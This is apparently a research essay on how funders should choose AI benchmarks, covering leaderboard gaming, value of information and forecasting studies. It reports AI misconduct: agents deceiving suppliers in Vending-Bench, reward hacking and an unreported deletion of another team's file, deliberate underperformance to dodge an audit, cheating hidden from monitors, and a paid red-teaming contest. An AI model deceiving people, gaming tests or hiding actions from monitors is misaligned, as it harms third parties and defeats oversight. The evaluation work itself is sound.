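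A single result doesn't show how fast models improved, but evaluators can often find out by running older models on the new test. Epoch AI estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% on MirrorCode. Scores collected this way may even be more reliable than scores collected over several years, because nobody could have trained the older models on a test that didn't exist. Adamczewski's programs are a partial exception, because most models have probably seen the original code. The method only works if older models can do some of the tasks and companies still offer those models. Where it works, funders have less reason to look for a test that will last four more years than for one that includes tasks models could do two years ago.

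Burnham would like more small benchmarks built quickly. A team could publish a few of its hardest tasks as a trial and switch to another project if models pass them. Before that, it could spend an afternoon asking a coding agent to do one task. AI can also help build benchmarks, and Adamczewski guesses, with little confidence, that it doubles his speed. It helps less with ideas. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

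Cheap, short-lived tests could probably show whether AI can do something yet about as well as expensive ones, and each would give developers less to aim at. That advantage disappears if the tests are all alike. Ten small benchmarks that each require copying an existing program amount to one lasting target, because a developer can train on thousands of other programs. Short-lived tests also don't discourage investors, who may find a test that AI passes on its first day especially exciting. For an ability that companies already want to sell, a funder should probably still prefer a varied series of small tests, with older models run on each. A long-lived test is easier to justify when customers have little use for the ability and people mainly need to know how fast it is improving.

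### How well designers predict a test's life

Adamczewski concluded from MirrorCode that designers can underestimate AI even when they think they have allowed for progress. GPQA's makers were luckier, but they can't have planned for reasoning models, which did not yet exist in their current form. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that makers decide in advance under what conditions they will revise or retire a benchmark, which doesn't require them to guess the date.

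Forecasts of AI progress suggest how precise such a guess could be. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By March she thought the forecast was much too low, yet November's figure of 27 hours, on METR's new tasks, was close to it. The range from 15 to 40 hours is 1.4 doublings, so even a well-informed forecaster, looking less than a year ahead on a familiar scale, was unsure by about five months of progress at the current pace. Someone proposing a new kind of test, which will take a year to build, should expect to be much less certain.

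## Avoiding leaderboards and other invitations to compete

A test's makers decide how to publish its scores. One option is a leaderboard, a public table that ranks AI systems by their scores and that its operators update as new systems come out. Some critics of benchmarks think tests should not have leaderboards, because a leaderboard gives developers something to win. But a test's makers can choose each feature of a leaderboard separately.

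### The parts of a leaderboard

A public ranking places one model above another even when their scores barely differ. If one model balances 17 of LedgerTest's 20 folders and another balances 16, chance could easily explain the gap, but only one company can advertise that it came first, which gives the other a reason to keep working on the test. But without a ranking, outsiders can't easily see who is ahead or whether the rest are catching up, which a government may want to know.

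When published results name the developers, each company gets the credit or blame for its score and so has a stronger motive to improve it. Anonymous scores would still show how far AI has come, but a hospital couldn't use them to choose a model, and nobody could hold the worst performer to account.

When anyone can submit a system, small teams may build one especially for the test, since a high place brings them attention they could not afford to buy. If the test's makers accept no entries, they miss better prompts or tools that outsiders might have found, so their own scores may understate what a model can do.

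Repeated attempts make hill-climbing much easier. Suppose a company enters ten versions of a model, all of which would score 45% on an endless supply of LedgerTest folders. With only 20 folders, the best of the ten will score about 62% on average, purely by luck. With 1,000 folders, it would score about 47%. But if a company gets only one attempt, a broken file reader can ruin a good model's score. The test's makers can fix such faults, repeat the run themselves and publish the average.

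The effort that prizes encourage does not always go into building better AI. In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan and Britain's AI Security Institute ran a contest that paid $171,800 to people who got AI agents to misbehave. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, 62,000 of them successful. The company hid the models' names during the contest. Without the prizes, fewer people would have attacked the models, and the models would probably have looked safer than they were.

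A public practice set lets entrants learn the format and lets outsiders check the quality of the questions, but it also gives developers something to train on or imitate. Keeping the questions private doesn't always prevent this. BB Arena ranks models on how many of 100 private websites and web services they can break into, and in late November 2026 Claude Opus 5 led with 22. The same operator offers practice targets for training AI, so a company that wants a higher rank can presumably buy training material from the organization that runs the test.

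### Diagnostic and hill-climbing tests

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of a study of safety benchmarks, distinguishes between diagnostic and hill-climbing benchmarks. People use the first to find out whether a system has reached some level of ability and the second to make systems better.

A test meant to diagnose what AI can do can also become a target for companies to optimize, whatever its author intended. Suppose a financial regulator commissions LedgerTest to learn when AI can match bookkeepers, who balance 16 folders on average, and publishes every model's score. A company whose model balances 14 adjusts the model and reruns the test each Friday until it balances 17, then advertises the result. Its rivals do the same. Companies are now optimizing their models for the regulator's test, even though the test itself has not changed.

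If a score of 16 instead triggered a compulsory audit, the company would rather score 15. It could train the model to fail a folder or two on purpose, and the regulator would think the model weaker than it was. A funder therefore learns more from what a company would gain or lose by a high score, and how easily it could practice for the test, than from an applicant's stated purpose.

### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

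Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as an academic project and became the best-known public ranking of language models. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, which gives each AI model a score. The gap between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%.

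*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 2 million head-to-head contests on Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that a few companies had tested many versions of a model privately and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions privately in the month before it released Llama 4.

To test how much this practice helped, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine others between them.

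Companies also collect the requests that visitors send to their models. The researchers estimate that Google had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models that anyone can download had received 29.7% between them. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test designed to resemble the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warns of the risk that models will overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

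The operators replied that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. Arena also pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, and that the margins of error on the two identical copies overlapped. Arena estimated that a developer who tested 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in. Singh and colleagues had reported much larger gains in simulations, about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

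The disagreement is mostly about how widely the versions' scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of two versions will on average score 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 27 about 2 standard deviations above it.

| Versions tested | Gain if the standard deviation is 5 points | If it is 11 points | If it is 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 25 |
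| 10 | 8 | 17 | 46 |
| 27 | 10 | 22 | 60 |
| 50 | 11 | 25 | 67 |

Arena's figure fits a standard deviation of 5 points, roughly what chance alone produces after 3,000 votes. The margins of error on the identical copies imply about 11. A standard deviation of 30 would require versions that really differ in quality, and then much of the gain would be genuine. Gains that come from luck mislead the public. Arena argued that helping developers find their best model is good, but that won't reassure a funder who worries about acceleration, because real gains mean that developers are using the public's votes to improve their products.

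Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on Arena's leaderboard. But the programmer Simon Willison, who has no model in the ranking, was also disappointed that Arena's first reply did not address companies picking their best score from dozens.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including for private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer can test, perhaps to three at a time. Arena made the weaker promise that if a developer tests more than ten versions in parallel, it will mark the developer's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrive after release. A developer who tests exactly ten avoids the label and, if the versions' scores have a standard deviation of 11, still gains 17 points, which is as large as the gap between the identical copies.

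### A contest without a league table

Test makers can start a contest without a formal ranking. Vending-Bench tests how much an AI agent can earn by running a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) charts each model's average balance over the year without assigning places. But Andon Labs also announced that a Grok model had beaten the newest Claude Opus for the first time, by $10,537 to $9,235.

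These are averages of six runs each. If single runs had a standard deviation of $2,500, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about $1,400, so chance could explain a gap of $1,300. Anyone can pick out the top model on a chart that names models, including METR's chart of time horizons. Error bars help careful readers, but they don't stop a company from claiming a record.

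Andon Labs also found that all three models deceived their suppliers. Opus invented price histories, Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A safety researcher would probably care more about this deception than about which model earned the most, and a developer who trains on the final balance could make it worse. Andon Labs could have reported the deception first and given the balances as a range, so that readers learned roughly how capable the models were without seeing a record to beat.

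### Ranking models by how often they cheat

Some tests encourage companies to compete on safety. On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan launched a public site that compares named models on 17 safety benchmarks. One benchmark measures reward hacking, or cheating by exploiting loopholes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports each model's rate of cheating across 25 scenarios and keeps the test items private.

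*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash most, at 62.8%. The gap between these two is far too big to be luck, but the order among the models that cheated least is less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

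Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes for a race to the top, in which companies compete on safety as well as ability, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). This race would be good if companies could win only by making their models more honest, but Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has just taught its models to game the tests.

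Part of the difficulty is detection. When the AI Security Institute measures cheating, it has an AI monitor read each agent's reasoning and actions. The monitor can miss cases, so the institute treats the rates it finds as minimums. A developer could improve its score on a test like that by making its model cheat less or by making the cheating harder to spot.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) deals with this by planting known loopholes in computer tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Efroni also tests whether a warning in the prompt prevents exploits that the warning doesn't mention. Unlike Gray Swan, Efroni has released all the tasks and records of what the agents did. Other researchers can check the work, but developers can also train their models to avoid only those loopholes. A funder who wants a ranking to stay meaningful should pay for new loopholes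 that developers haven't seen.

Competition to reduce cheating may also speed up AI somewhat, because customers will trust an honest agent with more work. It is still easier to defend than competition on hacking, where models rise in rank by getting better at the ability people fear.

Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers. Gray Swan says OpenAI and Anthropic use its security products, and those two companies made the seven models that cheated least. That looks awkward, but one of Gray Swan's partners also got bad results. Nvidia is helping it build 12 more benchmarks, and an Nvidia model did worst at resisting hidden malicious instructions, with a 94.3% chance of giving in to at least one of 15 attacks.

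### Comparing models in public with less of a race

Public comparison has benefits. Most public data on the safety of AI models comes from the companies that make them, and an outside table gives customers and journalists something to check it against. Outsiders can also check the table's operators. Singh and colleagues could find fault with Chatbot Arena largely because the site had published so much of its data.

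The evidence that rankings improve the worst performers is weaker. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and the later Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, but Anthropic had released both before the site opened, so the public ranking can't have caused the improvement. Companies also have commercial reasons to want agents that follow instructions.

Makers of ability tests can keep much of the information and remove some of the incentive to compete by reporting only whether a model has passed a threshold, such as the bookkeepers' 16 folders. Companies then gain nothing by going from 17 to 19, though forecasters can't see a model approaching the threshold. A company just below it would also have a strong reason to try again. A model that gets 70% of folders right on average has a 24% chance of passing on one attempt at a fresh set of 20, and a 74% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.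 Threshold reports therefore need a limit on attempts and more than 20 tasks.

Limiting the number of versions a developer can test helps with ordinary scores too. A developer restricted to three versions gains less than half as much from luck as one who tests 27, by the arithmetic in the table. Publishing every score is better still, because readers can then look at the average instead of the best.

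Test makers can also delay publishing results. At the pace METR estimated in November 2026, the length of the tasks that leading models can handle will about triple in six months, so by then a company has little to gain from advertising the old score. Regulators could get the result immediately, in confidence. The public would have to wait, which matters little for a bookkeeping test but is a serious loss if the test shows that a model already on sale can break into hospitals' computers.

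## Estimating what a proposed measurement would tell forecasters and decision-makers

Delaying a result does harm only if somebody would have acted on it sooner. A funder choosing between proposed tests must likewise guess, before any scores exist, who would learn something from each test and whether they would act differently. Decision theory offers a standard way to estimate this. Forecasting researchers have developed related measures that don't depend on what decisions people make.

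### The value of information

The value of information is the expected value of the best choice someone can make after seeing a result, minus the expected value of the best choice they can make now. If *a* is an action, *x* is the result and *V* is how well things turn out, the formula is:

E[maxₐ E(*V* | *a*, *x*)] − maxₐ E(*V* | *a*)

Suppose a company is about to release a model that has a 10% chance of being able to break into power stations' computers. If the model can do this, releasing it without a safeguard will cause expected damage of $500 million. Checking every customer's identity would prevent all the damage but cost the company $80 million in lost sales. Assume the company cares about the damage as much as if it had to pay for it. Without more information, the company should skip the identity checks, because 10% of $500 million is $50 million, which is less than the checks would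 cost.

An invented test, GridTest, raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and for 5% of harmless ones.

| Result | Chance of this result | Chance the model is dangerous | Expected damage without the safeguard | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 12.5% | 64% | $320 million | Add the safeguard |
| No alarm | 87.5% | 2.3% | $11 million | Skip it |

The company's expected loss with the test is $20 million, which is the sum of 0.125 × $80 million for the safeguard and 0.875 × $11.4 million for damage the test fails to prevent. The expected loss without the test would be $50 million, so the information is worth $30 million. A perfect test would be worth $42 million.

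The value depends heavily on the cost of the safeguard, even though the test and its results stay the same.

| Cost of the safeguard | Best choice without the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Add it | 0 |
| $30 million | Add it | $16 million |
| $50 million | Either | $34 million |
| $80 million | Skip it | $30 million |
| $200 million | Skip it | $15 million |
| $400 million | Skip it | 0 |

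In the bottom row, an alarm raises the estimated chance of danger from 10% to 64%, a large change in a forecast. But 64% of $500 million is $320 million, less than the safeguard's $400 million cost, so the company skips the safeguard anyway and the test is worth nothing to it. In the top row, the safeguard is so cheap that the company should add it even after a reassuring result.

With an $80 million safeguard, the company should act once the chance of danger passes 16%, which is 80 divided by 500. News that moves its estimate from 15% to 17% therefore has some decision value, even though a larger move from 10% to 15% has none. Coefficient Giving made a similar point when it asked for "action-guiding" forecasts. Even in an important election, a rise in a candidate's chance of winning from 45% to 60% gives most people no clear reason to do anything differently.

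The formula also assumes that the company acts on what it learns. If there is a one in five chance that the alarm reaches someone who will add the safeguard, the $30 million falls to $6 million. Soares's doubt that anyone would act amounts to saying that this chance is very small. Ngo's criterion, that a test should motivate a useful response, amounts to asking for the table's last column before anybody builds the test. If a public test informs many decisions, the funder should add up their values.

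A free result can't make a perfectly rational decision-maker worse off on average, but it can hurt someone who trusts it too much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a test on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common kind of software flaw. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts. Suppose GridTest's makers believe that it catches 99% of dangerous models when it really catches half. Without the test, a company would have added a $10 million safeguard. If the test raises no alarm, the company drops the safeguard, and its expected loss rises from $10 million to about $26 million.

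### Measuring what forecasters would learn

A funder often can't list the decisions a test might affect, let alone estimate their value. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure how much an answer would change someone's beliefs, which is simpler. It also calls this "value of information", but it measures only the answer's value for forecasting, without accounting for what anyone would do with it.

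McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, explain the measure. A forecaster starts with a probability *P*(*U*) for some distant event *U*, such as AI causing human extinction by 2100. A nearer question *c* will have a yes or no answer. The forecaster estimates how likely "yes" is and what *P*(*U*) would become after each answer. The value of the question is:

*P*(*c*) × KL(*P*(*U*|*c*) ‖ *P*(*U*)) + *P*(not *c*) × KL(*P*(*U*|not *c*) ‖ *P*(*U*))

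KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. For an event that either happens or doesn't, KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)]. It is zero if the forecast stays the same and grows as the new forecast moves away from the old one. The weighted sum is the improvement the forecaster should expect in a logarithmic score, which is higher when the forecaster gave a higher probability to what happened.

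Someone who is already nearly certain has little left to learn, so the raw numbers are hard to compare between people. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide each number by the most that a person with that starting forecast could learn, which is −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is *P*(*U*). An oracle who revealed whether *U* would happen would score 100%.

GridTest scores 46% on this scale because it is expected to remove 0.148 of the 0.325 units of uncertainty about whether the model is dangerous. The score is the same whether the safeguard costs $10 million, $80 million or $400 million.

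The institute's second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much an answer would narrow a disagreement between two people. It starts with how much each would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. Adding the two gains gives the disagreement:

*D* = KL(*p*₁ ‖ *p*₂) + KL(*p*₂ ‖ *p*₁)

The value of discrimination is today's *D* minus the *D* forecasters should expect after learning the answer to *c*. Suppose a worried expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and a skeptic puts it at 1%. An evaluator will report whether AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown.

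| | Worried expert | Skeptic | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 1% | 0.61 |
| If the evaluator finds the ability | 25% | 5.5% | 0.34 |
| If not | 15% | 0.5% | 0.52 |

The expert and the skeptic also disagree about how likely the finding is. If the expert puts it at 50% and the skeptic at 10%, their odds are 1 to 1 and 1 to 9. The institute takes the geometric mean of the odds, here 1 to 3, or 25%. The expected disagreement is then 0.25 × 0.34 + 0.75 × 0.52, or about 0.47, 23% less than now. If the evaluator does find the ability, the gap in percentage points widens slightly, from 19 to 19.5. Disagreement still falls by this measure because the expert's estimate drops from 20 times the skeptic's to less than five times.

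### Skeptics and worried experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute applied these measures to a real dispute in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half skeptical. The skeptics were nine "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and two experts in the field. The worried participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

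The participants read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31 hours. By the end, each group could summarize the other's arguments well, but their forecasts barely converged. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

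The institute asked both groups to look for "cruxes", questions that would mostly have answers by 2030 and would change people's estimates the most. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as replicating by itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would change their estimates. The worried experts would become somewhat less worried if AI progressed for years without such a finding.

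This is encouraging for funders of dangerous-capability tests, but the effects were small. The institute expected one of its top cruxes to close about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair of participants. It also found that for at least half of the people in each group, the answer to some question would be "at least 5-10% as informative" as hearing from an oracle whether AI had caused a catastrophe. The best question could differ from person to person, so the METR question alone may not have reached 5% for half of each group.

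A very confident skeptic must think it unlikely that any evidence will persuade them. A forecaster's estimates after each possible answer, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is, must average out to the present estimate. Someone at 0.12% can therefore assign at most a 1.2% chance to ever learning something that raises the estimate to 10%. The institute adds that if one question could settle the dispute, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

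A test that is 5% as informative as a perfect one may still be worth running. Suppose GridTest were much worse and raised an alarm for 40% of dangerous models and 15% of harmless ones. It would score about 5% on the institute's scale. If the safeguard cost $50 million, the test would be worth $11 million, a quarter as much as a perfect test. It would be worth $6 million, or a seventh as much, if the safeguard cost $80 million, and nothing if the safeguard cost $120 million. A test's value to forecasters is therefore a poor guide to its value to decision-makers, unless the funder also knows how close the decision-makers are to changing their decision.

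Ordinary benchmarks looked less promising in the study. Progress in many AI abilities did not seem to be a strong crux, and neither did AI's near-term economic effects. A high LedgerTest score would probably not have changed either group's views much. The institute thought better benchmarks might make better cruxes in the future.

A measurement's value also depends on whom the funder wants to inform. The worried experts' best questions were mostly about alignment, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI seeking power in harmful ways, so a test that settles one group's main doubt may do little to settle the other's. In both groups, one very informative question was whether the participants' peers would change their minds, which suggests that some results change minds by first persuading a few trusted people.

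### Finding better questions by interview

McCaslin and colleagues tested whether researchers can find informative questions on purpose. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people remaining) by 2100. They then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot, first for a date in the near future and then for later ones, producing a chain of events called a "conditional tree". The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough for people to agree later on what had happened.

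Eight superforecasters then rated the questions. The researchers compared 13 of the questions with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Among those due between 2050 and 2070, they were 11 times as informative, but chance could explain that difference.

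| Question | Origin | Average share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI kill many people by 2050, with an ineffective response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems take away many people's money, votes or freedom of movement by 2030? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| How much revenue does deep learning bring in by 2030? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Does OpenAI announce that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence? | Websites | 0.28% |
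| Does a computer pass the Turing test in a well-known bet? | Websites | 0.27% |

"Nine times" is a ratio between small numbers, and even the best interview question gives about a sixteenth of what an oracle would. The comparison also favors the interviews, because the experts could win money for producing the most valuable questions, while the websites' users picked questions that interested them. The exact ratio means little because there were only eight judges, and they made some of their forecasts in under a minute. The comparison is still good evidence that popularity is a bad way to choose questions, and a funder might reasonably suspect that it is a bad way to choose benchmarks too.

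Most of the top questions are about events in the world, such as whether AI will kill many people, and a funder can't commission a test of those. A funder could still adapt the interviews by asking what test result would change someone's estimate, and by how much. The full process took too much work for most grants, but McCaslin and colleagues suggest shortening the interviews to one or two questions each and using language models to generate and sort the questions.

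Such estimates can mix beliefs about what AI systems are able to do with beliefs about how people will respond. Experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if AI systems had by 2030 taken away many people's money, votes or freedom of movement. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary wondered why, since a frightening event might also make governments take the danger seriously. The institute answered that only four to six experts had rated each question, and that they might doubt that this kind of event would provoke a useful response. In the institute's study of the 22 participants, the worried group had expected a series of deadlier warnings to lower the risk. An alarming test result could also raise or lower people's estimates, depending on whether they expect anyone to respond. The institute's measure counts a change in either direction as information, so a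 funder should ask about the ability and the response separately.

### Why the estimates may be wrong

All these measures rely on people knowing how they would react to news they haven't had yet. Nobody has checked whether the participants in either study know this, but McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking when the first questions resolve in 2030. There is already some reason to doubt it, because many of the 22 participants who changed their estimates during the eight weeks did not credit the arguments they had heard for the change.

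In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger describes how slowly he updated his expectations about AI progress. At the start of each of the last few years, he believed that rapid progress might well continue, but "on some level" expected it to slow down. Measurements kept rising, and by March 2026 he had come to see continued fast progress as the default. If someone had asked him in 2023 how a particular benchmark score would affect his view, he might have predicted that he would change his mind much faster than he did.

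Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI. Berger writes that new models are reaching benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters or experts had predicted. Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, agrees in *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated and We Should Stop* (2026), though he had hoped forecasters would do better. His exceptions include studies of how much AI helps people. In METR's first trial, for example, experts expected AI to save programmers a lot of time, but the programmers took longer when they used it.

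This can badly distort an estimate of a test's value. If the company in the example thinks its model has a 2% chance of being dangerous instead of 10%, it will value GridTest at $2.8 million instead of $30 million. Underestimating this chance can also make a test look too useful. If the true chance is 60%, the company should add the $80 million safeguard whatever the GridTest result, so the test is worthless and waiting for it only delays the safeguard.

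According to Berger, experts have recently predicted the pace of AI progress more accurately than superforecasters have. That weakens the conditional-trees ranking, because all its judges were superforecasters or people with similar records. But it is unclear whose judgment a funder should use instead. An organizer of annual AI forecasting surveys, commenting on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), noted that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 had done about as well on one-year predictions as people who expected it later. The organizer added that the surveys show how fast AI is moving compared with expectations and who predicts it best, but were never meant to guide important decisions directly.

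Even an informative result may never reach anyone who can use it. Rosenberg says that forecasts on public websites are hard to cite in government reports because they rarely come from the kinds of experts officials rely on, so his institute recruits such experts. A researcher who runs a forecasting platform for social scientists thought that the vast majority of organizations interested in forecasts would do nothing substantial with them. If that is also true of organizations interested in AI tests, a funder shouldn't treat a ministry's polite interest as evidence that the ministry will act.

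### Results that changed decisions

The clearest cases come from AI companies' own safety policies. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stronger protections against theft of the model and its use in making biological and similar weapons. The company could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model crossed the policy's danger threshold, though its tests had not proved that it did. In July 2025 OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, without definite proof that the system could help a beginner cause severe biological harm.

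The evidence that testing caused these safeguards is fairly strong. The companies had written down in advance what they would do, and when they did it, they cited their assessments of the models as the reason. But each company judged its own model, so outsiders can't tell what it would have done without the tests. The cases also don't refute Alfour's complaint that no outside evaluation had made a company restrict a model.

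Under these policies, a company adds a safeguard unless it can rule out the danger. An alarming test result wouldn't change that decision, so a test has decision value only if it might show convincingly that the safeguard is unnecessary. Few capability tests can do that, since a model that fails might succeed with more help.

Measurements have also influenced funders. Rosenberg reports that his institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an earlier forecasting project, partly inspired Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for benchmarks. Forecasters in the tournament expected most existing benchmarks to saturate within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks did little to explain why people disagreed about AI's impact. Open Philanthropy told the institute that the tournament had played a role, and cited it in the public explanation of the call. This is good evidence that the tournament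 had some influence on the $25 million program, though the program might have gone ahead anyway.

The effect on Coefficient Giving's later plans is harder to trace. Berger cites METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index among the reasons he now takes rapid progress more seriously. He writes that the organization's leaders have paid more attention to the possibility of very powerful AI arriving soon, and that a colleague, Claire Zabel, is building a team to prepare for it. But he also cites AI systems doing real engineering work, and the goal of preparing for fast progress dates from early 2025. The growth in the funder's technical safety grants, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, should not be credited to benchmarks. Berger says better AI had made practical safety experiments easier, so money and talent had become the main limits.

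Much of the remaining evidence is private. Rosenberg says his institute has informed AI companies' decisions about their safety policies and advised senior American national security officials, but he can't share the details. He also says its tests of AI's own forecasting ability interested senior officials, but he doesn't say they acted on the results. One commenter doubted that the advice improved the companies' policies, and without the details, readers can't judge whether it did.

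### The closing of Coefficient Giving's forecasting fund

In February 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It had recently closed a call for AI tools that support forecasting and sound reasoning. It had planned to grant $8 million to $10 million through that call, but now expected to fund fewer projects. The fund became inactive on March 30, though Coefficient Giving still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, including its program on advanced AI. It gave no reason in either announcement.

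In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Marcus, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction website Manifold, estimated that funders linked to effective altruism had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and had little to show for it. He credited other grants with laws, lives saved from malaria and hens freed from cages, but he knew of hardly any case where a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision. He thought people had started with a tool they enjoyed using and then looked for problems to solve with it.

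Marcus was happy to see the fund close, but his essay came afterwards and doesn't explain Coefficient Giving's decision. A commenter who put the fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million welcomed the change for a different reason, which was that forecasting projects would now presumably have to meet the same standards as other grants in each field.

In his reply, Rosenberg conceded that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream" he had. He compared his institute to think tanks and publishers of public data, whose benefits are real but hard to measure. He argued that governments and philanthropies spend billions of dollars on AI policy, so it makes sense to spend a very small fraction of that on finding out whose predictions to trust. Marcus answered that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should assume they overrate it. A member of the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting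 advice, thought funders had spent too much on websites and research and too little on helping particular institutions with particular decisions.

In the discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a Founders Pledge employee who is also a superforecaster argued that no important institution would respond differently to a forecast of 63% than to one of 65%, so there is little point in paying for more accuracy. When he investigated a grant to start a forecasting team at a security think tank, almost everyone he interviewed valued the process more than the numbers, because it made people state their disagreements and break their reasoning into steps.

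That defense works less well for AI tests. Experts might learn something by arguing over what a test should measure, but the test costs money and may speed up AI even if nobody uses the scores. Another participant, who considered AI evaluations a very good bet, thought the strongest version of Marcus's argument would be an attack on them.

A benchmark funder could answer part of Marcus's challenge with little effort. Before making a grant, she could ask the applicant to name a decision, the person who will make it and the score that would change it, then ask that person whether they agree. A year after the results came out, she could check what the person decided. After twenty grants, she would know roughly how far to trust applicants' claims.

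## Weighing forecasting value against steering value

A ministry may use a test result as an applicant promised, while AI developers respond to the same test by changing what they build. A funder has to judge these two effects separately, because a test can steer developers well or badly whether it is very informative or almost useless for forecasting.

| | Good, or at least harmless, if developers work on the score | Harmful or pointless if they do |
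|---|---|---|
| High forecasting value | Gray Swan's tests of cheating | Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons |
| Low forecasting value | BBQ, a test of bias | MMLU today |

Gray Swan's cheating rates help people predict which agents they can leave unsupervised. A developer who actually lowers its agent's rate has also made the agent more honest.

General measures of ability can be just as informative. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. But unless developers game the index, they raise that score by making AI more capable, which a funder worried about acceleration wants to avoid.

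BBQ describes two people, leaves out the information needed to answer a question about them, and checks whether a model picks the stereotypical answer. A better score will hardly change anyone's forecast of AI progress, though users will probably get fairer answers.

MMLU, a large set of exam questions, is now of little use. According to Understanding AI, a newsletter, GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test came out in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting their scores. In 2020 MMLU belonged in the same cell as Epoch AI's index, so a funder can't assume that a test will stay in its original cell.

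### When a funder wants developers to optimize

Suppose the results of an ability test are worth $3 million to the people who use them, but the test would do $10 million of harm if developers trained for it. If *q* is the chance that they do, the test's expected value in millions of dollars is 3 − 10*q*, which is positive only when *q* is below 30%. Now suppose the results of a safety test are worth only $1 million, but the test would do $10 million of good if developers trained for it. Its expected value is 1 + 10*q*, or $6 million when *q* is 50%. The funder should therefore hope that developers train for the safety test but not the ability test.

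The $10 million of good depends on developers making their models safer instead of gaming the test. It also depends on the test measuring something other than ability, and a test can be called a safety test without doing so.

### The "Safetywashing" screen

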